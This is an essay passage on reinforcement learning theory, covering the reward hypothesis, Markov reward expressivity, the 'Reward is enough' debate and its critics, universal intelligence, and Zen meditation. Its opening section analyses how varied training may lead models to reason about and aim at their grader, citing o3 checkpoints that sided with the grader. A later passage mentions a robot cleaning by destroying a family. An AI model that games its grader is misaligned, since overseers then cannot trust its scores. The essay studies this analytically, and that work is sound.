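### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If training sometimes produces reward-seeking and sometimes does not, some feature of the training should help to explain the difference. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety is one such feature. Suppose a model reasons about its grader on a share p of its attempts. In the simplest version of such a model,

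change in p ∝ p(1 − p) × (success rate with such reasoning − success rate without it)

If reasoning about the grader raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the probability p that the model reasons this way grows slowly at first, because the model rarely does it and so reward rarely strengthens it. p grows about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. But the model is also learning to do the task directly, and once direct attempts also succeed 80% of the time, p stops growing.

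The variety of a model's training tasks affects whether it improves faster at doing each task directly or at working out what graders will reward. A model that makes 1,000 attempts at one task gets plenty of practice at doing that task directly. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it gets only ten at each, but it can still practise working out what graders will reward on all 1,000. In the essay's simulations, even a model that starts with only a slight tendency to reason about reward ends up doing so if its training is varied enough.

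This assumes that reasoning about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The essay's model also assumes that gains in direct skill at a task do not help a reward-seeker do that task, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. Nobody had tested the model when the essay appeared.

Apollo Research's later paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes a similar prediction. It sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

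The prediction does not single out reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also a strategy that works across many tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. A model that aimed only to pass tests could behave just like one that aimed for a high score, as long as passing tests determined the score.

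### What this implies about people

Turner cited people as evidence that agents trained by reward need not pursue it, since people learn from reward and mostly do not try to stimulate their own reward signals. Critics replied that people do not learn from reward alone, so we can infer little from their aims about an agent that does. This objection also limits what we can infer about people from o3. The model also did not learn from reward alone, since it was pretrained first.

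The comparison is also loose because a grader is more like an examiner than like dopamine. A model can read about graders and guess what they will score highly, as a pupil can with examiners. A pupil who studies only what will be in the exam is aiming at marks, something in the world that she knows about. Her brain's reward signal is more like the update to a model's weights, and for most of history nobody knew it existed.

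Even so, o3 is a useful case because the same training run produced checkpoints that differed greatly in how much they sided with the grader. An observer could not tell how strongly a checkpoint aimed at reward just from the fact that it had learned from reward, since all of them had. Its knowledge of what the grader favored would not help either, because the early and late checkpoints had learned from the same kind of documents. In people too, understanding a reward makes it possible to aim at it, but whether they do also depends on what their experience has taught them to care about. For example, a neuroscientist who knows how dopamine shapes her habits may still go home to see her children, not to get the dopamine.

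## Which goals a single reward number can express

A neuroscientist who goes home to see her children need not be aiming at reward, but a reward function may still describe her goals. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004), every goal or purpose can usefully be understood as trying to get the highest total, on average, of a single number that the agent receives over time. This means that everything the agent cares about goes on one scale, scores for separate moments add up to a total, and only the average total counts when the outcome is uncertain.

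Sutton means the reward hypothesis to apply to people too. He and Julia Haas discussed moral judgement in terms of reward in 2023, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Taha gives the example of someone who picks up their litter partly because other people will approve.

The hypothesis matters a great deal if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy defined it. If no reward can express a goal, nobody can give that goal to an agent that only maximises reward, however capable the agent is.

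A weak version of the hypothesis is trivially true, because an observer can fit a reward function to any fixed policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks all policies in the right order. A learner in a complicated world rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

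### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent visits two rooms in a fixed order and must press either a red or a blue button in each. The goal is to press the same colour in both rooms. Let the reward depend only on the room and the button. In the first room, red earns *a* and blue earns *b*. In the second, red earns *c* and blue earns *d*.

| First room | Second room | Total reward | Meets the goal? |
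|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | a + c | Yes |
| Blue | Blue | b + d | Yes |
| Red | Blue | a + d | No |
| Blue | Red | b + c | No |

The two matching policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two mismatched ones. So no choice of rewards can make each matching policy earn more than each mismatched one, because the matching pair would then earn more in total. For example, a reward of 1 for red in each room gives two reds a total of 2, but two blues earn 0, the lowest total of the four policies. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies c and d by the same γ in every policy.

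In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used the opposite goal, in which the agent must choose a different action in each room. They showed that any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. They also generated random goals for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some goals had no matching reward function. The share of goals with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

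Some everyday goals cannot be expressed by adding up fixed scores for individual actions. Suppose a dinner host wants guests to come if they accept and stay away if they decline. Whatever fixed scores the host gives to accepting, declining, coming and staying away, the totals cannot rank both kinds of reliable guest above both kinds of unreliable guest.

The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the whole history. The agent gets 1 after the second room if the colours match and 0 if they don't, so both matching policies earn 1 and both mismatched ones earn 0.

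The agent also needs memory. Suppose a TD learner stores one value for each button in each room, and presses red and blue equally often in the first room. In the second room, each button then earns a reward of 1 on half of its presses. The learner values both at 0.5 and can't learn which to press unless it remembers what it did earlier. With 20 rooms there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of presses, or just over a million, so an agent that treats each as a separate case will hardly ever meet the same one twice.

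Often the agent needs only a small part of its history. In the two-room case, a reward for single actions works again if "second room after red" and "second room after blue" count as different states. But someone has to know in advance which part of the past matters.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to one history or another. They proved that a reward for single steps can express these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

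| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
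| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step |

Continuity lets us turn preferences into numbers. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. If we set the apple at 1 and the chocolate at 0, and she finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana is worth 0.7. Independence ensures that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

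The first four conditions therefore give every history h a number u(h), its utility. The reward for each step could simply be the change in utility that the step brings, but that change may depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition removes this dependence. If t is a single step and t·h is the history in which h follows t, then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual sum of discounted rewards, except that the discount γ(t) can differ from step to step. Suppose a walk through the rain has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. If the walk leads to coffee worth 10, the outing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it leads to tea worth 6, the outing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The walk reduces coffee's advantage over tea from 4 to 3.6, and it would shrink any other difference by the same proportion.

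The two-room goal breaks this rule. In the second room, red is the better choice if red was chosen in the first, but the worse choice if blue was. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove a preference but cannot reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem holds in both directions, so anyone who writes down a reward for single steps accepts all five conditions, knowingly or not.

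The theorem concerns whether a goal can be described as maximising reward. It does not imply that anyone aims at the reward. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. They describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also rewards herself for every improvement on the previous day. She could collect this extra reward forever by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. If she also penalises herself equally for getting slower, the gains and losses cancel out over each cycle. The best way to train is then the same as it would be without these extra rewards and penalties, and her goal is still to finish in under four hours.

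### Human goals that may not fit

Philosophers have attacked the completeness condition most. Bowling and colleagues cite Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. A judge may think that a long sentence is more just and a short one more merciful, without thinking that either is better overall or that they are equally good. If she found them equally good, making the short sentence slightly more just would make it better than the long one, but if she cannot compare them, she may still be unable to rank them after that change.

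Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports that Alison Gopnik raised a similar example in a 2026 discussion of the hypothesis. It was the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of the painter Gauguin, whose duty to his family and drive to paint could not be measured on one scale. Michael DeWeese replied that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for comparing things as different as eating an apple and walking on a beach. He thought apparent violations of the conditions might come from the shortcuts that limited brains have to take.

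Dopamine signals vary so much between neurons and brain regions that it is doubtful the brain values everything on a single scale. Even if it does, that would explain how the brain settles on an action, not whether the person judges that action to be better. Gauguin had to either leave his family to paint or stay, but he could have left without believing that painting mattered more than his family.

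It is harder to find a sensible goal that violates transitivity. A smoker might always prefer smoking one more cigarette to stopping, because one cigarette makes no noticeable difference, but would rather never have smoked than smoke for forty years. Her preferences are circular. Most people would see this as a reason for her to reconsider, and Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can be circular.

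A fixed limit on the risk of disaster can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible but will accept at most a 1% risk of death. He can make a safe trip or a risky one. On some days, there is an even chance that rain will keep him at home with no food and no risk.

| Plan | Average food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 0% |
| Risky trip | 10 | 2% |
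| Safe trip unless it rains | 0.5 | 0% |
| Risky trip unless it rains | 5 | 1% |

On a dry day he chooses the safe trip, because the risky one exceeds his limit. If it might rain, he chooses the risky trip. This switch violates independence, since the same chance of staying at home applies to both trips. A large penalty for death does not reproduce his choices either. If the penalty is 500 units of food, the risky trip scores 10 − 0.02 × 500 = 0 on a dry day, which is less than the safe trip's 1. It also scores less when it might rain (0 against 0.5).

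The forager's goal is not obviously sensible, though. If the sky clears, he faces the same trip he would have refused on a dry day. Whether or not he sticks to his plan, applying the limit before and after the sky clears gives conflicting results. In response to evidence that people choose irrationally, Bowling and colleagues argue more generally that people may pursue a goal badly even if the goal meets all the conditions. This accounts for mistakes, but not for a person who understands the conflict and still wants the limit.

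Absolute priorities violate continuity. A parent may feel that no sum of money could justify any added risk to her child's life. Continuity implies that an extra pound would exactly compensate for some small enough chance of the child's death, but she would reject any such trade. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a set of conditions for goals with strict priorities, in which a lower priority counts only when the higher ones are tied. Few parents follow such a rule, since they accept the small risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to birthday parties.

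Temporal indifference fails whenever the value of the next step depends on what has already happened. For example, a taxi driver who goes home after earning a target sum values another fare only if he is still short of the target. As in the two rooms, the solution is to add the relevant fact, here the day's earnings, to the state. Temporal indifference is therefore the easiest condition to repair, provided the agent can keep track of the right facts.

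Some goals depend on what the agent could have done, rather than on what happens. For example, someone may want to be free to leave her job, even if she never leaves it. Two careers with the same events could differ in how well they meet this goal, but Bowling and colleagues' framework has to treat them as equally good. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal and prove that ordinary rewards typically cannot express them.

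### Several rewards instead of one

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an intelligent agent should keep separate rewards for separate objectives. They argue mathematically that adding up objectives with fixed weights rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a musician can devote herself to her career (scoring 10 for career and 0 for family), devote herself to her family (0 and 10), or compromise (4 and 4). If career has weight w and family has weight 1 − w, the compromise always scores 4, while at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. No weighting selects the compromise, although many people would choose it.

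Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single reward for states and actions can replace several only if the rule for combining them is equivalent to giving each a fixed weight. Except in special cases, this excludes rules that put one objective strictly first, maximize the lowest-scoring objective, or count how many objectives reach a threshold.

But one number is enough to represent the musician's compromise. If we score each life by the lower of its two totals, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. This score just can't be written as a sum of rewards for each moment. Strict priorities are a stronger case for several rewards, because in general no single number can represent them at all.

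Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals must deal with hunger, thirst, pain and social needs, some of which are urgent while others can wait for hours or days. Part of the human prefrontal cortex may put these on a common scale, but the weight of each need changes, so food counts for more when a person is hungry. A single reward is still possible, because the state can include hunger. Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines hunger and thirst into one number.

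Separate rewards have a practical advantage. An agent that has learned how much food and how much water each place provides can change its plans as soon as water becomes more important, while one that recorded only the combined reward has to learn again. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári also observes that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives.

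The standard reply is that an agent with several rewards still has to act. Even if the musician knows how each life would go for her career and her family, she needs a rule for combining the two, and that rule will rank her options. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximizing one reward will cover this special case. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the general problem has several rewards, and that having only one is a special case.

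The final ranking need not take the form of a single reward, although the reply is right that several rewards do not make a decision by themselves. A parent who puts her child's safety strictly first can rank all her options, so her preferences satisfy completeness and transitivity, but they violate continuity. Acting does not require a full ranking either. The judge has to pass some sentence, and can do so without having decided how justice compares with mercy in general.

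### "Three Dogmas" and its evolutionary critics

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, who worked on these results, later drew a broader lesson from them in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They criticise three habits in their field: modelling environments in more detail than agents, treating learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution, and assuming that every goal is a matter of maximising reward. They want to abandon the first two, but admit that the third, the reward hypothesis, does not really deserve to be called a dogma. They ask researchers to notice which conditions they accept when they write down a reward, and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as preferences.

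*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the more radical proposal to stop using reward functions and plan directly with goals and constraints. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on long tasks with rare rewards, such as the video game Zelda. This is mainly an objection to reward as a tool for learning and planning. A goal such as finishing the game is easy to express as a reward (1 for finishing, 0 otherwise), even if that reward is very hard to learn from.

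In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) argue that living things break two of the five conditions. They accept that having many drives is not enough to defeat the hypothesis, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula illustrates. They argue against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces ways of life that nobody can rank. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and neither is the better solution. That is true, but completeness concerns the preferences of one agent. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if no scale exists for comparing it with grass.

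Their argument against independence is better. Body temperature and water levels have lethal limits, so an animal's drives may work more like minimum standards to meet than quantities to maximise. But a lethal limit alone doesn't violate independence, because a reward function can include a large penalty for dying. Independence fails only if the animal, like the forager, keeps its chance of death within a fixed threshold.

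Under such a budget, the forager does best on a dry day by tossing a coin between the two trips, which brings 5.5 units of food on average at a risk of exactly 1%. An agent that maximises a single expected reward can never do better by tossing a coin between two plans than by choosing the better one, because the toss scores the average of the two. Researchers could therefore look for animals that mix safe and risky foraging in proportions that keep the overall risk constant, though they would have to rule out other reasons for variety, such as exploring or avoiding predators that learn their routine.

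## The argument that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

Even if a single reward number could express every goal, pursuing it might not make an agent intelligent. Silver and colleagues distinguish Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent goals, from their own reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one such goal.

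### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is to be hungry as little as possible. To achieve this, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to store them and remember where it put them. It may also need to bluff about where they are so that other animals don't steal them. The second example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is a measure of cleanliness. It has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones and remember where they are. It would do better still if it could predict messes from conversation and encourage young children to make less mess.

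The argument runs as follows:

1. The natural world is so complex that an agent cannot get much of even a simple reward, such as relief from hunger, without perception, memory, planning, social skill and other abilities.
2. An agent that maximises such a reward in that world must therefore have those abilities.
3. Many other rewards, such as avoiding pain or having offspring, would demand similar abilities, so the choice of reward matters little.
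4. Together, these abilities make up intelligence.
5. We can therefore understand intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward.
6. An agent that can keep improving its reward by trial and error will in time acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands.
7. A powerful enough learner of this kind, in a rich enough environment, would therefore become generally intelligent.

Silver and colleagues call the explanatory claim in steps 1 to 5 their hypothesis. It describes intelligent agents as maximising reward, without specifying how they work inside. Silver and colleagues call the engineering claim in steps 6 and 7, about what agents could learn from reward, a conjecture. Neither claim requires the agent to aim at reward.

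The explanatory claim is attractive because it identifies what an ability is for. A program trained to label photographs might learn to tell crocodiles from logs, but reward explains why the difference matters, and why a mistake is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker. Reward also explains why abilities work together. Researchers used to study the openings, tactics and endgames of Go as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero, rewarded only for winning, learned all of them at once and discovered new openings.

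The argument depends mostly on step 1, and how far step 1 holds depends on how close an animal comes to the maximum reward. Suppose a squirrel that eats nuts as it finds them gets 60% of the food it could get, one that also remembers where it stored nuts gets 90%, and one that bluffs as well gets 95%. Only a squirrel that gets the most food possible has to bluff. Real animals fall short of the maximum, so reward explains an ability only if the ability brings in more than it uses up.

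Easy shortcuts also weaken step 1, because a simple reward demands intelligence only where there is no easier way to get it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the robot could keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Vamplew and colleagues raise a similar worry about another of the original examples, an agent rewarded for every round pebble it collects, which might end up inventing new technology or founding a corporation. They compare it to the thought experiment about an AI that consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips. These are serious objections to building such agents, but an agent that could outwit humanity would be intelligent. A robot that earns the full reward by throwing every dish out of the window is a bigger problem for the argument, because it has no reason to learn language.

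### Roitblat on hidden structure

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat calls the argument circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares it to the explanation, given by a student in Molière, that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair if intelligence means only getting reward. But we can test whether a squirrel remembers where its nuts are without measuring its hunger, so a link between memory and hunger would be a discovery.

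Roitblat's other objection is that systems which seem to learn from reward alone succeed because their designers gave them the right representations. AlphaZero's network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each move, so the program never has to learn that it is playing a game, that players take turns or that it can't pile up the stones. Similarly, behaviourists found it easy to train pigeons to peck at a lit key because pigeons do this in a dark box even without a reward. Roitblat concludes that reward can select among the available alternatives but cannot create them, so a mouse thrown into a cave would not learn to fly like a bat.

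This barely weakens the explanatory claim, which allows for inborn structure. Silver and colleagues note that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar view. It endorses the hypothesis but says a human-like agent is likely to need a minimal set of components, whether built in or learned.

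The objection is stronger against the engineering claim. The best reply is that selecting among combinations can produce something new. If a game lasts 40 moves with 30 choices at each, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play it, and AlphaZero's designers did not specify which were good. They did specify what counts as a move, however, and Roitblat is right that a general agent would have to find its own way to represent an unfamiliar problem. Success at Go doesn't show that reward can teach this.

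### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov thinks the hypothesis revives two older theories that failed. One is behaviourism, whose stimuli, responses and reinforcement correspond to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues reply that, unlike behaviourism, reinforcement learning lets an agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but thought them less important than the history of reinforcement. The difference is still large, because a behaviourist explains an action by what followed similar actions in the past, whereas an agent that plans with a map can choose a route it has never been rewarded for taking.

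The other theory is that of economic man, who always seeks wealth by the most effective means. Glukhov argues that typical innovators can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose a little, because the rest of society gets most of the benefit. Many criminals would also earn more over their lives from legal work. One reply is that reward is not the same as money. An inventor may love the work, and a thief may care more about cash today than about a career. Silver and colleagues also assume that agents have limited memory and time, so mistakes and rules of thumb are to be expected. Glukhov anticipates part of this reply, saying that once a sense of calling and personal fulfilment count as rewards, it seems impossible to identify what the entrepreneur is maximising.

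Glukhov also argues that optimisation can improve a design but cannot produce an invention. A sender can protect a message from errors by sending it several times. Suppose each copy independently fails one time in ten, losing the message carries a penalty of 100, and each copy sent adds a penalty of 1. The expected total is 10 + 1 = 11 for one copy, 1 + 2 = 3 for two, and 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 for three, so optimising the number of copies gives two. A block code is a different design, which adds a short summary that the receiver can use to repair damage. If someone sends the numbers 7 and 5 followed by their sum, 12, the receiver can lose any one of the three and still work out the message.

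An agent that could only adjust the number of copies would never find this idea. An agent free to send anything could be rewarded for finding it, because the code protects two numbers with three transmissions, while repetition needs four. The obstacle is the narrow set of options, as Roitblat argued, not the single reward.

### Fitting a reward after the fact

An observer can always find some reward that fits a given behaviour, so the hypothesis may be empty. Roitblat cites an example from Chomsky's attack on Skinner, in which someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had been linked with a reward for saying so, and he would have had to make the same kind of assumption if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough* accepts that some reward function would fit a person, but argues that it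 is probably not worth looking for, because infinitely many are possible and the right one may keep changing.

Silver and colleagues accept that a reward chosen for the purpose can produce any behaviour. They make a "much stronger" claim, that abilities arise from rewards that were not chosen to produce them. Explaining grammar by a reward for grammatical sentences would be trivial, but on their account memory can arise from a reward for eating. This argument works well for the squirrel but is less convincing for people, because Silver and colleagues never specify what reward humans maximise.

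An explanation by purpose can fail when tested against the details. Roitblat takes an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. One theory held that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. But only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts. Explanations by reward should be testable in the same way.

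Gould and Lewontin also warned that a trait can be a by-product. Their example was the roughly triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which are richly decorated but exist only because the architect chose arches. Some human abilities may also be by-products. Glukhov doubts that reward can explain literature, theatre or philosophy. A defender of the hypothesis could say that language serves reward and that literature arose as a by-product, but then literary skill would not itself serve reward. Silver and colleagues partly allow for this when they write that reward drives "most if not all" abilities, although they also suggest that the hypothesis covers all intelligence.

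### Goals that are too hard to learn from

A reward can specify a task perfectly and still be almost useless for learning it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening a lock with a six-digit code. Only the right code earns the reward, but each failure rules out just one of a million possibilities, so an agent that tries them one by one will need about 500,000 attempts on average. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, and they admit that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They also say that learning over a very long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way.

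They reply that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can predict what it will observe and use the predictions to plan, or it can watch other agents. Someone who sees the owner open the lock needs only one attempt. This makes the engineering claim more plausible, but it changes the meaning of "enough", because reward still sets the goal while the agent learns much of what it knows from other signals. Tolman's rats, for example, learned their maze before they found food in it.

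### Evolution's share of the work

Evolution had solved much of the squirrel's learning problem before the squirrel was born. Silver and colleagues include reproductive success among the possible rewards behind natural intelligence. They say evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and learning from an inner reward may explain how it develops into an adult brain.

These are separate processes with different rewards. Vamplew and colleagues point out that reproduction is not a primary reinforcer, whereas the body has several signals for salt alone, from taste receptors to sensors that monitor the blood. If evolution built these signals and the brain that uses them, much of the squirrel's intelligence did not come from its own learning.

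Glukhov denies that evolution maximises reproductive success. He notes that much genetic change makes no difference to fitness, and that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by total mass. Plants are also a problem for step 3, because an oak reproduces in the same forest as the squirrel without remembering locations. Reproductive success in a rich environment therefore does not always require intelligence.

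A defender can answer that the two have different environments. Silver and colleagues treat everything outside the decision-maker, including its body, as its environment, so a small animal that lives on scattered nuts faces problems that an oak does not. This answer rescues step 3, but it gives even more of the credit to evolution, which supplied the body and the appetite that made finding food a problem for intelligence.

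### Intelligence as expected reward

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence by reward without listing any abilities. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

intelligence of π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. This favours agents that try simple explanations first.

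With only two environments, of 3 and 5 bits, the weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other would get 0.031 in total, less than the 0.078 for a generalist that scores 0.5 in both. For the same reason, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would rank below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward in each situation and usually repeats the best one.

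Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation out of their measure, so a gigantic table of ready-made answers could score as well as an elegant program. They also leave out understanding and consciousness, except where these improve performance. They allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent, but set this case aside because nobody could observe its intelligence. They accept that reward is internal in people, but place it in the environment because an agent with full control of its reward could give itself the maximum.

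Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the highest scorer is AIXI, an idealised agent, and that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the score gives very high weight to the simplest problems and lacks a real measure of difficulty. Complex environments can be easy, and Legg and Hutter themselves describe a very complex one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

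*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) treats the formula as measuring the goal-achieving aspect of intelligence, which seems the right scope. A high score would show that an agent gets reward in many environments, but not that it learned from reward or aims at it. The formula also doesn't support the prediction that one reward in one complex world would be enough to produce such an agent.

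In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) reviews six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation. He judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to the ordinary meaning, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. Reward maximisation does very well on simplicity but has problems with the other three.

Chen objects that the definition favours greedy agents. In the marshmallow experiment, children who waited got more marshmallows, and most people would call waiting the more intelligent choice. But the objection applies only to agents that maximise immediate reward. If waiting takes one step and γ is 0.9, two marshmallows later are worth 1.8 and one now is worth 1, so an agent that maximises total reward waits. Chen adds that a good final result may be luck. That is true of a single result, but luck has much less effect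 on an average over many situations.

Chen's objection about comparing people with machines is better. A program that plays a puzzle game may be built only to score points, while a person may give up points to have more fun, so their scores do not measure the same thing. Nobody knows how to put a person's inner reward on the same scale as a program's. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. But judging whether an agent benefits requires a standard of what is good for it, and that standard is very like reward.

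### What present AI systems show

In 2021 Silver and colleagues argued that learning from human data could not be enough for general-purpose intelligence. They wrote that data on squirrels collecting nuts, for example, would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Language models have since gained broader abilities by predicting human text than any agent has by learning from reward alone. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton acknowledge how general these models are, but expect the next generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience.

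The success of text prediction weakens the suggestion by Silver and colleagues that reinforcement learning agents may be the only feasible solution in a world as complex as ours. It does not refute the engineering claim, because there could be more than one way to build intelligence. But the success of systems that combine prediction with reward is not evidence for that claim. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* presents DeepSeek-R1 as a demonstration that a simple reward is sufficient for learning complex reasoning, but that reward was applied to a model already pretrained on text.

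A defender cannot support the explanatory claim about people by replying that the people who wrote the text developed their abilities in the pursuit of reward. That may be true, but it is the claim in question. Counting accurate prediction as a reward does not help either, because almost any training method would then maximise reward, and the hypothesis would lose the contrast that Silver and colleagues draw with prediction.

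AlphaZero is clearer evidence because it learned without human games, but Go is a very limited environment. Slides for a McGill University lecture on the paper by Silver and colleagues describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". If so, nobody has yet properly tested the engineering claim. Silver may do so. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), he has left DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly with about one billion dollars in initial funding.

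### Evidence that would count

To test the explanatory claim, researchers would have to name the reward first and measure it separately from the ability. If the claim is right, the ability should be stronger where it adds more to the reward. Glukhov's example of a web-building spider, which sees poorly but is very sensitive to vibration, looks promising as a test. He argues that the drawbacks and benefits of better eyesight have no common unit. But if eyes take food to maintain and better ones would help the spider catch few extra flies, both can be measured in food. The hypothesis then predicts better eyes in spiders that hunt by sight.

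It would count against the claim that all of intelligence serves reward if some abilities turned out to be by-products, or if some persisted even though they had always reduced reward overall. The claim cannot be tested in people until someone proposes a definite reward. A list that grows to include whatever each entrepreneur or novelist cares about would not be definite enough.

The best evidence for the engineering claim would be an agent that starts without human data, receives one simple reward in a rich world, and develops language and social skills that nobody programmed into it. Its world would probably have to contain other agents it benefits from communicating with. Researchers could repeat the experiment with other rewards, since step 3 implies that similar abilities would develop. They could also train a copy to observe and predict the same world without reward, to measure how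 much the reward contributed.

The claim would look less plausible if designers kept having to add a separate reward for each ability, or if every simple reward led only to a narrow skill. A single failure would be weak evidence against it, because a defender could always say that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment not rich enough. To rule out that excuse, both sides would have to agree on the agent, the environment and the amount of experience before training began.

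## The claim that meditation pursues no goal

Silver and colleagues explain human abilities by the reward they help people to get. Some Buddhist teachers describe a way of meditating in which the meditator isn't trying to get anything. Their descriptions suggest an argument against treating the mind as a pursuer of goals:

1. Intelligence is the pursuit of goals.
2. In some kinds of meditation, a person is awake and attentive but pursues no goal.
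3. The pursuit of goals therefore does not cover the whole human mind.

Most of the support for step 2 comes from Zen and Tibetan Buddhism.

### Just sitting

The Japanese monk Dōgen (1200–1253) studied Zen in China and came home in 1227 determined to teach zazen, or seated meditation. In 1231 he defended it in a treatise that Waddell and Abe translate in *Dogen's Bendowa*, where he answers imagined questioners. One asks how sitting idly could help anyone reach awakening. Dōgen replies that this is like being in the middle of the ocean and saying there is no water. Another asks why people who have already awakened would go on sitting. Dōgen answers that practice and awakening are the same thing, so a beginner's first sitting is already the whole of awakening, not a means to something later, and awakening is no reason to stop. A third asks why Buddhists sit rather than stand, walk or lie down.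 Dōgen says it is simply the way Buddhists do it and that reasons "should not be sought elsewhere", though he adds that sitting is joyful.

In *Fukanzazengi*, a short manual, Dōgen asks sitters to stop judging things as good or bad. "Do not intend to make a Buddha," he writes, meaning they should not sit in order to become awakened. He calls the method "nonthinking", but he does not mean a blank mind. Waddell and Abe explain in a note that thoughts and perceptions come and go more clearly than usual in this state.

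Shunryu Suzuki, a priest who moved from Japan to San Francisco in 1958, taught this practice to Americans. He warned them against any "gaining idea", the thought of getting something out of zazen. In *Zen Mind, Beginner's Mind*, Suzuki (1970) says that anyone who practises for the sake of something is not truly practising. One reason he gives is that by the time a meditator reaches one ideal, the gaining idea will have produced another. He thought people could cook in the same way, without treating cooking as preparation for something else.

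### Tibetan non-meditation

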